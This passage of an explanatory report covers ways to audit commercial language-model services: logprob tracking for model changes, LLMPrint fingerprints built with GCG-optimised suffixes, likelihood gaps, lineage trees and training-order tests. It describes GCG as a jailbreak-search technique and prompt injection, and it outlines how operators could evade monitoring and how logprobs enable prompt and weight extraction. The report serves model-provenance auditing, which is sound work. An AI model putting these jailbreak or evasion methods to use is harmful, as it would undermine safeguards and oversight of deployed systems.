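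The unintended variation comes largely from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model does billions of such operations for each token.

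A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the operations. An auditor's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the service is. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which traced this variation to changing batch sizes and proposed software that gives the same result for any batch. Results can also vary with hardware, because a provider may send successive requests to different kinds of processor. Other researchers have used these differences to work out which hardware and software a service runs on.

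OpenAI and xAI say they can't guarantee identical results, even when the customer fixes the seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. Both also describe a "system fingerprint", a code for spotting changes in the server's configuration. Despite its name, this code doesn't show whether one model was derived from another.

GPT-4.1's logprobs vary enough that an auditor who required exact matches would wrongly conclude that the model changed every hour. Tests that rely on which of two tokens is more probable can also go wrong. If the tokens' true logprobs are −1.00 and −1.02 and the noise is about 0.05, their order may flip between requests. Auditors can address both problems by repeating each query, averaging the results and measuring how much the same model's logprobs vary.

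When a generated token is not among the 20 most likely, OpenAI's interface gives its logprob as −9999.0, a placeholder meaning "very unlikely". Even one of these placeholders distorts an average. If nine readings are −5 and the tenth is the placeholder, the average is about −1004.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues built a test around this noise, called logprob tracking. It checks whether an endpoint has changed between two dates, or whether two endpoints differ. The steps are:

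1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output with its top-k logprobs. Repeat this N times on each date.
2. Make a table with a row for each request and a column for every token that appears in any of the lists.
3. If a token is missing from a request's list, fill the gap with the lowest logprob on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Average each column separately for the two dates.
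5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens to get a score, S.

Here is an invented example with two requests a day and a top-2 list. The numbers in brackets are filled in.

| Request | "the" | "a" | "an" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, first | −0.50 | −1.30 | (−1.30) |
| Monday, second | −0.54 | −1.34 | (−1.34) |
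| Tuesday, first | −0.62 | (−1.50) | −1.50 |
| Tuesday, second | −0.66 | (−1.54) | −1.54 |

The averages are −0.52, −1.32 and −1.32 on Monday and −0.64, −1.52 and −1.52 on Tuesday. They differ by 0.12, 0.20 and 0.20, so S = 0.52 / 3 = 0.173.

The researchers use a permutation test to check whether that is more than noise. They repeatedly split all the rows into two random groups and recompute S. If the date makes no difference, the real split's S should be typical of the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as high as the real split's, and a p-value below a chosen limit, such as 0.05, counts as a change.

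In the example, the other two ways of pairing the rows give scores of 0 and 0.04, so the real split stands out. But with only three possible pairings, p can't fall below 1/3, however large the change. With ten requests on each date, there are 184,756 ways to divide the rows between the dates, enough for p to fall much lower.

### How sensitive is it?

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange from five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model, 290 in all. Some versions were trained further, for 1 to 512 steps. Others had random noise added to their weights or some of their weights removed. They mixed the test prompts with ordinary chat requests so that the batches would produce realistic noise.

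Two methods that use only text served as comparisons for logprob tracking. MMLU-ALG tests for changes in accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and MET compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The AUC here is the chance that an altered model scores as more different from the original than the original does when compared with itself.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per endpoint per year |
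| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking has a clear lead over MET. Its lead over the algebra questions is small, and the intervals overlap, so its low price is the stronger argument for using it. The costs assume GPT-4.1's rates and one round of prompts an hour. A round of logprob tracking is a single request, so collecting ten requests after a change takes ten hours. Running a complete 20-request test every hour would still cost only nearly $3 a year.

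The differences in sensitivity are larger for some kinds of change, such as removing weights. With an AUC of 0.9 as the threshold, logprob tracking detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while MMLU-ALG required the removal of about 6% and MET required half. Chauvin and colleagues also report that logprob tracking reliably detects one step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small add-on matrices, was hard for every method to detect. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

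Using a 33-token prompt instead of the single letter raised the AUC by only about one percentage point, presumably because most changes to a model affect all of its output a little.

### Watching live services

The researchers then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and collected more than 1.7 million responses. They did not know when a model had really changed, so they used a strict threshold. They compared each set of 24 requests with the next 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this part of the study could have missed many of the small changes that the method detects in the laboratory.

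Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while 11 were on the 71 run by Chutes, a provider that hosts other developers' models. Models with published weights accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, which they see as a sign that such models are less stable than users expect. But OpenAI and xAI together ran only 33 of the endpoints, so most of the sample presumably consisted of models with published weights anyway.

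No provider confirmed a specific change. The researchers asked four of them about changes suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes probably didn't involve the weights. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the service converts tokens to text.

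Logprob tracking can therefore detect that a service has changed, but it can't establish whether one model descends from another. New hardware, a new hidden instruction or an entirely different model can all trigger it. It is also too sensitive for tracing a model's origin. A fingerprint has to survive the changes that logprob tracking is designed to catch, and the test detects a difference for a copy with one extra training step as well as for an unrelated model.

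Tracking a model for changes can still help an investigation. An auditor who queries a suspect service in March and again in May needs to know whether both sets of results concern the same model. Hourly tracking would also show if the service changed the day after an accusation, although it wouldn't show why. An operator could evade this tracking by recognising the monitoring prompts and returning stored answers, or by refusing requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This blocked one-token tests on OpenRouter, but OpenAI's reason is unknown.

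### Why providers restrict probabilities

Neither the documentation from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic nor the answer on Google's forum explains why logprobs are missing, but security is one likely reason. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues and a separate team led by Nicholas Carlini (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*) used logprobs to extract proprietary information from commercial models, including the size of a model's internal representation and the weights of its output layer. Neither team recovered a whole model, but providers tightened their interfaces afterwards.

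Logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, makes such attacks easier. If the bias affects the reported probabilities, a customer can push any token into the top-k list and read its reported probability. In October 2026, xAI listed this setting as unsupported and Anthropic ignored it in its OpenAI-compatible interface, while OpenAI still offered it.

Providers have other reasons to restrict access to logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used logprobs to reconstruct a hidden prompt, and many companies regard their prompts as trade secrets. A rival distilling a model can also learn more from its probabilities than from its text alone. A less creditable reason is that customers find it harder to notice a switch to a cheaper version of the model without logprobs.

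Auditors lose a good deal when services don't return logprobs. They can still monitor models for changes, because *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a text-only method, tested on 131 endpoints. Tracing a model's descent is harder. Kim and Lee found that their screening method, which uses the probabilities of ordinary text, stopped working entirely without logprobs.

They propose a compromise transparency standard in which every service returns one logprob per token, the least demanding disclosure that they tested and found sufficient for screening. A service computes this number anyway, so returning it should take almost no extra work, and it reveals much less than a list of 20 logprobs. It still carries some risk, because Yang and Wu's method can rebuild the full probabilities even from the top token's logprob alone. A provider adopting the standard would probably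 want to remove logit bias, or at least make sure that it doesn't affect the reported numbers.

With only one logprob, auditors also couldn't run tests based on the overlap between top-k lists or score a passage of their own. Kim and Lee would use the results only to decide which models to examine more closely.

The larger obstacle is that the leading developers are moving away from returning logprobs, and an operator serving a copied model has even less reason to provide them. Chauvin and colleagues hope that customers will demand logprobs, especially for models whose weights are already public. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold logprobs for those models, since anyone can download the weights and compute every probability. A regulator could also require services to give logprobs to approved auditors without offering them to every customer, which would address most of the security concerns.

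## How do specially built prompts test whether one model comes from another?

An auditor whose suspect model returns logprobs must still choose which prompts to send. Many ordinary questions are of little use, because models trained on largely the same text tend to prefer the same next word. Hu and colleagues presented LLMPrint in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It uses a computer search to build prompts on which a particular base model slightly favours one word over another. The auditor then counts how often the suspect favours the same word.

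LLMPrint draws on prompt injection, an attack in which text given to a model contains instructions that override its operator's. The attack works because a short string of well-chosen tokens can steer a model's output, and LLMPrint uses the same weakness to set up its comparisons.

### A choice between two words

A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, as a spam filter does with email. A language model works similarly when it picks the first token of a reply, with every token in its vocabulary as a class. LLMPrint uses only this first token and narrows the choice to two words, such as "tiger" and "wolf".

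Every prompt starts with the same instruction, "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by a suffix of about 20 tokens. The suffix is different for each pair of words and usually looks like gibberish. Here are some invented probabilities for one prompt:

| Model | "tiger" | "wolf" | Margin | Bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Copy of the base model with further training | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1 |
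| Unrelated model | 0.05 | 0.41 | −2.10 | 0 |

The margin, m, is the logit of the first word minus the logit of the second. Subtracting their logprobs gives the same number, so an auditor doesn't need the suspect model's logits. The bit is 1 if the first word has the higher logit and 0 if the second does.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest 400 words, 20 in each of 20 categories such as animals, drinks and programming languages. Both words in a pair come from the same category, so they start with similar probabilities and a suffix can bring them close together. With Meta's Llama-3-8B as the base model, LLMPrint recognised 95.6% of the derived models that had been trained further when it used these pairs, and 80.0% when it used pairs of random tokens. Leaving out the fixed instruction lowered the rate from 95.6% to 91.1%.

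Each word must also be a single token for the base model. A suspect model with a different vocabulary might split "tiger" in two, and the comparison would then no longer work as intended. The results hardly changed when Hu and colleagues used only words that are single tokens for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, so an auditor can allow for different vocabularies this way.

### Why the preference should be slight

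A prompt that simply told the model to say "tiger" would be useless, since nearly every model would obey. LLMPrint needs a preference that depends on details of the base model's weights. It searches for one by minimising a loss, a number that is lower for better prompts. The part of the loss meant to make the fingerprint unique is

L = −log σ(m) + α|m|

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) and α is a weight that the auditor chooses. σ(m) is the first word's share of the two words' combined probability. For the base model in the table, it is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The first term of the loss falls as the base model's preference for the first word grows, while the second penalises a strong preference in either direction. With α = 0.4, the two terms add up as follows:

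| Margin m | −log σ(m) | 0.4 × \|m\| | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.400 | 1.713 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 0.511 | 0.162 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.200 | 1.249 |

The minimum follows from a little calculus. When m is positive, the slope of the loss is α − 1 / (1 + eᵐ). Setting this to zero gives eᵐ = (1 − α) / α, so

m = ln((1 − α) / α)

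For α = 0.4 this is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. When m is negative, the loss falls as m rises towards zero, so there is no second minimum there. At the minimum, the first word's share is exactly 1 − α, or 60% here.

This works only if α is below 1/2. At 1/2 or above, the loss is smallest at m = 0, where the two words are exactly tied. Hu and colleagues use α = 0.5 by default, so this part of the loss pulls their prompts towards a tie. The search is unlikely to end in an exact tie, though. LLMPrint also measures which word the base model prefers after the search, so it doesn't matter if the model sometimes prefers the second word.

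A slight preference helps identify a model because small differences between models can reverse it. An unrelated model has different weights, so there is no particular reason to expect the same preference. A derived model keeps most of the base model's weights, so it should usually share the preference. Although a single shared preference proves nothing, a few hundred together can show that one model comes from another.

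Two experiments support this reasoning. When Hu and colleagues built prompts around a single target word, with no second word to balance it, the test identified 98.9% of derived models but also flagged 86.3% of unrelated ones. Very small values of α, which allow large margins, also raised the false positive rate. A later text-only method is designed to produce a large margin on the base model, but Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* that very strong changes to a prompt can also work on unrelated models.

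But a slight preference is also easy to lose, and if α is too large, LLMPrint misses more derived models. The search therefore also minimises a robustness loss, weighted by β, which is meant to favour preferences that survive further training and quantization. Hu and colleagues tested a version that replaced their losses with the one from IPGuard, an older method for ordinary classifiers that also looks for inputs near the boundary between two classes. This version recognised none of the derived models, which they attribute to the missing robustness objective. Their experiments with β are harder to interpret. They report that setting β too low raises the false positive rate, when one would expect it to make the test miss derived models instead.

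### How the search finds a suffix

The search uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a technique that other researchers developed to find strings of text that make models ignore their safety training. The suffix starts as 20 placeholder tokens, each an "x". Each round then goes roughly like this:

1. Calculate from the base model's weights which token swaps in the suffix look likely to lower the loss.
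2. Try out a random selection of these swaps, each replacing one token.
3. Keep the swap that gives the lowest loss, and start the next round from there.

The first step uses gradients, which only estimate the effect of a swap, so the second step checks the candidates by running the model.

Hu and colleagues run 1,000 rounds for each of 300 word pairs. Building a fingerprint takes about 60 GPU-hours, or some 12 minutes per prompt. An auditor does this once for each base model and can then use the same prompts on any number of suspect models. Fewer rounds would save GPU time and only slightly reduce detection. For Llama-3-8B, 200 rounds gave a true positive rate of 91.1% and 500 gave 94.4%, while 1,500 gave no improvement over the default 1,000.

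The search seems necessary. Hu and colleagues also tried a hand-written prompt injection instead of the optimised suffixes, but in text-only tests it identified only one of 90 derived models that had undergone further training.

### From preferences to a verdict

The 300 bits from the base model form a reference string, and the suspect's answers to the same prompts form a second one. The auditor calculates the share of positions at which the two strings agree. To decide how much agreement is suspicious, the auditor first sends the prompts to several models known to be unrelated. If their average agreement with the base model is μ and the standard deviation is σ (no relation to the function σ(m) above), the threshold is

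τ = μ + zσ

where a higher z makes the test stricter. In an invented example, unrelated models agree with the base model on 60% of the prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3%. With z = 3, the threshold is 60% + 3 × 3% = 69%, or 207 of the 300 prompts. A suspect that agrees on 246 prompts (82%) is well above that, so the auditor flags it. A suspect that agrees on 200 (67%) passes, even though it agrees more than the average unrelated model does.

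Hu and colleagues use a less strict z of 1.64. If the unrelated models' scores follow a normal distribution, about 5% should exceed the threshold. They estimate μ and σ from 13 models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Falcon models. None of the 13 appears in the main tests.

This step is needed because unrelated models do not agree with the base model half the time, as coin flips would. Hu and colleagues report an average Hamming distance (the share of bits that differ between two strings) of 0.40 for derived models and 0.86 for unrelated ones, so the unrelated models agreed with the base model on only about 14% of the prompts. This may be because models share many ordinary word preferences, and the suffix overrides these only in the base model and its descendants.

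The unrelated models' scores also had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 points if each prompt were an independent flip of a biased coin. Unrelated models therefore differ in how much they agree with the base model, and the auditor has to measure this variation. If the 13 calibration models behaved like the unrelated models in the test, the threshold would be around 27%, so a derived model could disagree with the base model on most prompts and still count as a match.

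Random variation in a service's logprobs will flip some bits, since the margins are small by design, but a few flips among 300 prompts barely change the score.

### When neither word is on the list

A service that returns only the top k tokens may leave out one or both words. If only one is listed, it is the more probable of the two. If neither is listed, the auditor can't tell which one the suspect model assigns the higher probability.

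Hu and colleagues' rule gives a word missing from the list a logprob of 0 and sets the bit to 1 if the first word's logprob is at least as high as the second's. When both words are missing, the bit is therefore 1, which counts as agreement wherever the base model's bit is also 1. If the base model prefers the first word on 270 of the 300 prompts, a suspect model whose lists never contain either word would agree with it on 90% of them, even though those lists show no preference between the words.

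A more basic problem with the rule is that a logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, so a missing word would beat a listed word with a logprob of −0.5. Hu and colleagues presumably meant a *probability* of 0, which would handle this case correctly but still give a 1 when both words are missing.

Neither problem probably affected their results much. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the true positive rate after further training was 95.6% whether they used full probabilities or lists of the top 20 tokens. For quantized models, it fell from 87.5% with full probabilities to 83.3% with the lists, a difference of one model out of 24, and there were no false positives in either case. So either the code handles missing words more sensibly than the printed rule, or the words were nearly always on the list.

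Hu and colleagues have published the code, so an auditor can check which rule the code applies before using it. Lists of five or eight tokens are riskier. It would be safer to leave out every prompt where neither word is listed and calculate the agreement on the rest. The auditor should also set the threshold using lists of the same length from the unrelated models.

### How well it worked

The main experiment used five base models, ranging from the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 to Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Hu and colleagues collected popular descendants of each from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The collection had 463 variants with further training and 230 quantized ones, all in a common format called GGUF. Each variant counts as a derived model for its own base model and as an unrelated model for the other four.

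The table gives the true positive rates with logprobs and with text only. In the text-only version, the auditor sends each prompt 100 times and checks which of the two words is more often the first token.

| Base model | Further training, logprobs | Further training, text only | Quantized, logprobs | Quantized, text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
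| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.903 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.957 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.951 | 0.961 | 0.952 | 0.889 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.967 | 0.867 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Some of these rates are based on very few models. SmolLM2 had only ten quantized descendants, so its 0.900 means LLMPrint missed one. Combining all five base models gives more stable figures. With logprobs, LLMPrint recognised 438 of the 463 variants with further training and 214 of the 230 quantized ones.

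The reported rates imply three false positives in 2,772 comparisons between a base model and an unrelated variant, or about 0.1%. This is far below the 5% that the choice of z would suggest, which shows that the normal distribution is only a rough approximation here. The comparisons aren't independent, since each variant appears in four of them, and a rate of zero for one base model doesn't rule out false matches.

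LLMPrint also worked on two larger base models. With logprobs, it recognised every further-trained descendant of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 94.9% of the quantized ones. For Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it recognised 92.3% of the further-trained descendants and 93.8% of the quantized ones. There were no false positives for either model. Merged models are harder to recognise because only part of their weights comes from the base model, but LLMPrint recognised 64 of 70 merges that included Llama-3-8B.

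A service might also reject the prompts because they look odd. Hu and colleagues tried two filters designed to catch prompt injection. The stricter one, which measures how improbable a prompt is as ordinary text, blocked 19% of the fingerprint prompts. With the remaining prompts, the true positive rate was almost unchanged. An operator who knows the method and tries to defeat it is a more serious threat.

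### The models it missed

Hu and colleagues compared the missed models with their base models on MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, three standard tests of knowledge and common sense. They took each missed model's largest drop in accuracy and averaged these drops for each base model. With logprobs, the drops averaged 20 percentage points for descendants of Mistral-7B, 14 for those of Llama-3-8B and 13 for those of SmolLM2. They conclude that the missed models have moved too far from the base model to be recognisable, and that the fingerprints themselves aren't fragile.

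That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The gray-box test missed only 25 models with further training, and just two of them came from Qwen3-8B. The drops were also much smaller for some base models, at 9 points for Qwen3-8B and 5 for DeepSeek's model. The argument would be stronger with the same figures for the models that LLMPrint recognised, because training a model for a narrow task often lowers its general scores.

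A company might still want a copied model that scores lower. For example, it might train a general model only to sort insurance claims and not care that the model gets worse at science questions. The licence could still apply to such a model, and LLMPrint may miss it.

### What logprobs add

The text-only version did nearly as well as the gray-box version, which uses logprobs. It recognised 424 of the variants with further training, compared with 438 for the gray-box version, and 204 of the quantized variants, compared with 214. It did better in two of the ten comparisons in the table. Its false positive rate was higher but never above 1.5%.

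The main difference is the amount of work. With logprobs, an auditor needs one query per prompt, or 300 in all, while the text-only version needs 30,000. Verification took 14 seconds with logprobs and 28 minutes without them. On a paid service, the extra queries also cost more and are easier for the operator to notice.

Sampling adds errors too. The base model in the first table gives "tiger" a probability of 0.30 and "wolf" 0.20. In 100 replies, "tiger" should come up about 30 times and "wolf" about 20, but the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 7, so "wolf" will appear more often than "tiger" by chance about 7% of the time. The text-only rule also treats ties as a preference for the first word, so if neither word comes up in 100 replies, the bit is 1.

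Hu and colleagues found that the true positive rate for Llama-3-8B levelled off at around 100 queries per prompt, but at 200 the false positive rate rose to 9.3%. They attribute this rise to a greater chance of spurious agreement with more sampling. That is hard to reconcile with their own gray-box results, which had no false positives for this base model. More sampling brings the counts closer to the true probabilities, so the text-only results should approach the gray-box ones. Until someone explains the rise, an auditor who changes the number of queries should recalculate the threshold for the new number.

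### A less favourable test

Other researchers have since tested the text-only version and got much worse results. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared LLMPrint with its own method on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. LLMPrint's AUC was 0.516, hardly better than guessing. With false positives limited to 1%, it recognised only 7% of the related models.

They estimated that the full method would take more than 240 GPU-days across all their experiments, so they used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and 200 rounds of search instead of 1,000. These reductions probably explain some of the gap but not most of it, since Hu and colleagues still recognised 91.1% of Llama-3-8B's further-trained descendants with only 200 rounds.

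The format of the prompts mattered more. A chat model normally receives each question inside a template, which marks the user's turn and often includes a default instruction from the developer. A model that has only had its initial training receives the bare text. When the base model had only had its initial training, the search built its suffixes for bare text, but most suspects received them inside a template. LLMPrint's AUC was 0.428 in these cases, compared with 0.615 when the base model was a chat model. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent bare text to every model, and the overall AUC rose to 0.625.

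That is still poor, and it was possible to tell the pairs apart. Another text-only method, which compares the next words models choose after ordinary sentences, reached 0.988 on the same pairs when every model received bare text.

The scoring in *Stemma* may also have put LLMPrint at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each base model, because unrelated models may agree with one base model more than with another. *Stemma* calculates its overall AUC by ranking the raw agreement scores for 14 base models together, without that adjustment. It also counts two models with a common ancestor, and a chat model paired with the model it came from, as related pairs, whereas Hu and colleagues look only for descendants of the base model.

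Zhang and colleagues didn't test LLMPrint with logprobs, so their results don't directly contradict the gray-box figures. Logprobs would remove the sampling errors but not the problem with templates, since a different template changes the probabilities themselves. Commercial chat services usually add a template that customers can't switch off, and many add hidden instructions too. When Zhang and colleagues varied the hidden instructions, retrieved documents and sampling settings in another experiment, LLMPrint's AUC was 0.551.

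An auditor using LLMPrint on such a service should therefore build the prompts with the template that the suspect is likely to use. If the base model is public, the auditor can also run a few known descendants with a similar template and plausible hidden instructions, and check that the test recognises them. If it doesn't, a low score from the suspect is very weak evidence about where it came from.

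## What can the probabilities of ordinary text show?

LLMPrint's prompts are slow to build and look odd enough for an operator to filter some out. Other gray-box tests avoid both problems by using ordinary text. One kind compares the probabilities that the suspect and base models assign to the same passages. Another checks whether the suspect model's probabilities reflect the order of the base model's training data.

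### The sequence-likelihood gap

Kim and Lee asked what an auditor could learn from normal use of a service, without controlling the prompts or planting anything in the model. Their measure, the sequence-likelihood gap, needs no training and works with one logprob per token.

The simplest gap of this kind is the difference between two models' average logprobs on the same passage. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use this version:

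S(model) = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

gap = S(suspect) − S(base)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. The logprobs below are invented examples for the five-token text "The ferry leaves at noon".

| Token | Base model | Derived model | Unrelated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | −1.2 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| ferry | −4.0 | −3.8 | −2.9 |
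| leaves | −1.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 |
| at | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| noon | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Average | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.6 |

The derived model has a gap of 0.1 and the unrelated model a gap of 0.3. The unrelated model's differences from the base model are some positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. In a text this short they could easily have cancelled completely, which is one reason to use a lot of text.

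Cancelling matters less when the suspect generated the text. If a model picks tokens according to its own probabilities, its average gap over enough text approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. To estimate it, the auditor needs the suspect's logprob for each generated token, which the service supplies, and the base model's logprob for the same token, which the auditor computes. This helps explain why one logprob per token from the service can be enough.

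Kim and Lee tested 182 variants from six families. The AUC of 0.85 to 1.00 measures how well their method distinguishes descendants from other models in the same family. At 0.85, a non-descendant would look closer to the base model than a real descendant in 15 of every 100 random pairs. That error rate would be acceptable to an auditor deciding which of 50 services to examine first, but it is far too high for an accusation. Kim and Lee therefore recommend the method for triage and say it falls short of "enforcement-grade proof".

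Without logprobs from the service, the auditor can still score its text with the base model, but has no probabilities from the suspect model to compare with those scores. Kim and Lee found that methods comparing the wording of replies can still be used if the auditor knows the prompts.

An operator can also defeat the test with a hidden instruction, such as one to say "midday" instead of "noon". The suspect might then give "midday" a logprob of −0.1, while the base model, which scores the text without the instruction, gives it −3.5. That single token adds 3.4 / 5 = 0.68 to the average gap, more than twice the unrelated model's gap in the table, so a real descendant would look unrelated.

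The gap can't identify which derived model a service is running, either. Two companies might fine-tune the same base model, one on legal documents and the other on recipes, and both resulting models could have a gap of 0.1. Kim and Lee also found that the gap can't show which models were derived from which.

### Recovering a family tree

Ogawa and colleagues recovered family trees, at least in part, but their method, TRACE, needs more information. The service must return logprobs for text the auditor supplies, and the auditor must know which model is at the root of the tree and have examples of every task used in fine-tuning.

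TRACE calculates the gap separately for each task. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later descendants inherit some of the increase. Suppose someone trains a base model on maths problems, and someone else trains the result on translation. To find the translation model's parent, the auditor measures its gap from each candidate:

| Proposed parent → child | Maths | Summaries | Translation | Score |
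| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths model → translation model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Base model → translation model | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Translation model → maths model | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

These numbers are invented too. The score is the largest gap minus either the second-largest gap or the size of the most negative gap, whichever is bigger. It is high only when the child improved on exactly one task and got worse at none, as a direct child should. Reversing parent and child changes the score, so TRACE can indicate which model came first. A plain similarity score can't, which is a serious drawback in a dispute over who copied whom. TRACE then picks the tree with the highest total score.

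Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. TRACE found the right parent for 74% of the models when it used the actual fine-tuning examples, and for 56% when it used other examples of the same tasks. Random guessing would get about 17% in a seven-model tree. A comparison method that uses only each model's top choice of next token, and is also given the root, got 62% and 51%. For trees based on Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE got only 23% without the original examples, worse than the 33% from declaring every model a direct child of the root.

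The conditions were also favourable. The researchers trained every model themselves with the same settings, included every generation and excluded merged models. An auditor investigating a secretive company would rarely know the fine-tuning tasks, let alone have the examples.

### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) base their test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* on the order of the base model's training texts, which is specific to one training run. They named it after the palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing shows faintly through later writing.

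A model usually gives a text a higher probability soon after training on it, and the effect then fades. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) shows this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It uses the loss, which is the negative of the average logprob, so a lower loss means a more probable text. After the model trained on a new text once, its loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps. The loss then rose slowly to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175 steps.

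The order of the training texts remains visible for much longer. Potts describes a copy of a model, saved at training step 80,000, that gave the highest probabilities to texts from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Texts from step 100,000, which the model had not yet seen, came last. A model trained in a different order did not show this pattern.

By contrast, the developers of Pythia, another series of open models, had earlier reported that memorised passages were spread evenly over the training run. Potts thinks they missed the pattern because they counted only word-for-word recall, whereas logprobs also detect passages that the model can no longer reproduce exactly.

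### How shuffling gives an exact p-value

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is statistically independent of the base model's training run. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order they used is one of a huge number of equally likely orders. If the null hypothesis is true, the suspect's probabilities are no more likely to match that order than any other. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible orders that would match at least as well as the real one.

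This requires no assumptions about the suspect model's design or training data, or about how similar unrelated models usually are. LLMPrint's threshold, by contrast, can only be as reliable as the sample of unrelated models used to set it.

Kuditipudi and colleagues measure the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the ranking of the values. Here is an invented example with five training texts:

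| Text | Position in training | Suspect's average logprob | Reference model's | Difference | Rank of difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −2.10 | −2.00 | −0.10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −3.45 | −3.50 | 0.05 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −1.52 | −1.50 | −0.02 | 2 |
| D | 4 | −2.68 | −2.80 | 0.12 | 4 |
| E | 5 | −3.00 | −3.20 | 0.20 | 5 |

With n texts, and d as the difference between a text's position and its rank, the correlation is

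ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Only B and C are out of place, by one position each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five texts can be ordered in 120 ways. One order gives a correlation of 1 and four give 0.9, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04.

The reference model, which the auditor knows to be independent of the training run, corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. Ranking the suspect's own logprobs without this correction would give a correlation of −0.2, and the match would disappear.

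Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 is unremarkable with 10,000 texts (p is about 0.16), but with a million, p is about 10⁻²³. A million texts have too many possible orders to list, so Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula for the p-value.

The guarantee holds only if the developer shuffled the training data randomly. If the developer saved encyclopedia articles for the end, any model good at predicting them could appear to match. Training in several phases doesn't break the guarantee if the developer shuffled the data within each phase, because the auditor can test one phase at a time.

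A match also shows only that the suspect model depends on the training order, which can happen without copying weights. Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same texts in the same order. In the tests, models from 1.4 billion to 12 billion parameters all matched that order, so a match can't show which of them a company copied. The test would presumably also flag a model trained from scratch on the same texts in the published order.

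### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have published their training data in order. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for each Pythia descendant and between one and five million for each OLMo descendant. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 34 of the 41. (Their abstract mentions six exceptions, but their detailed results show seven.)

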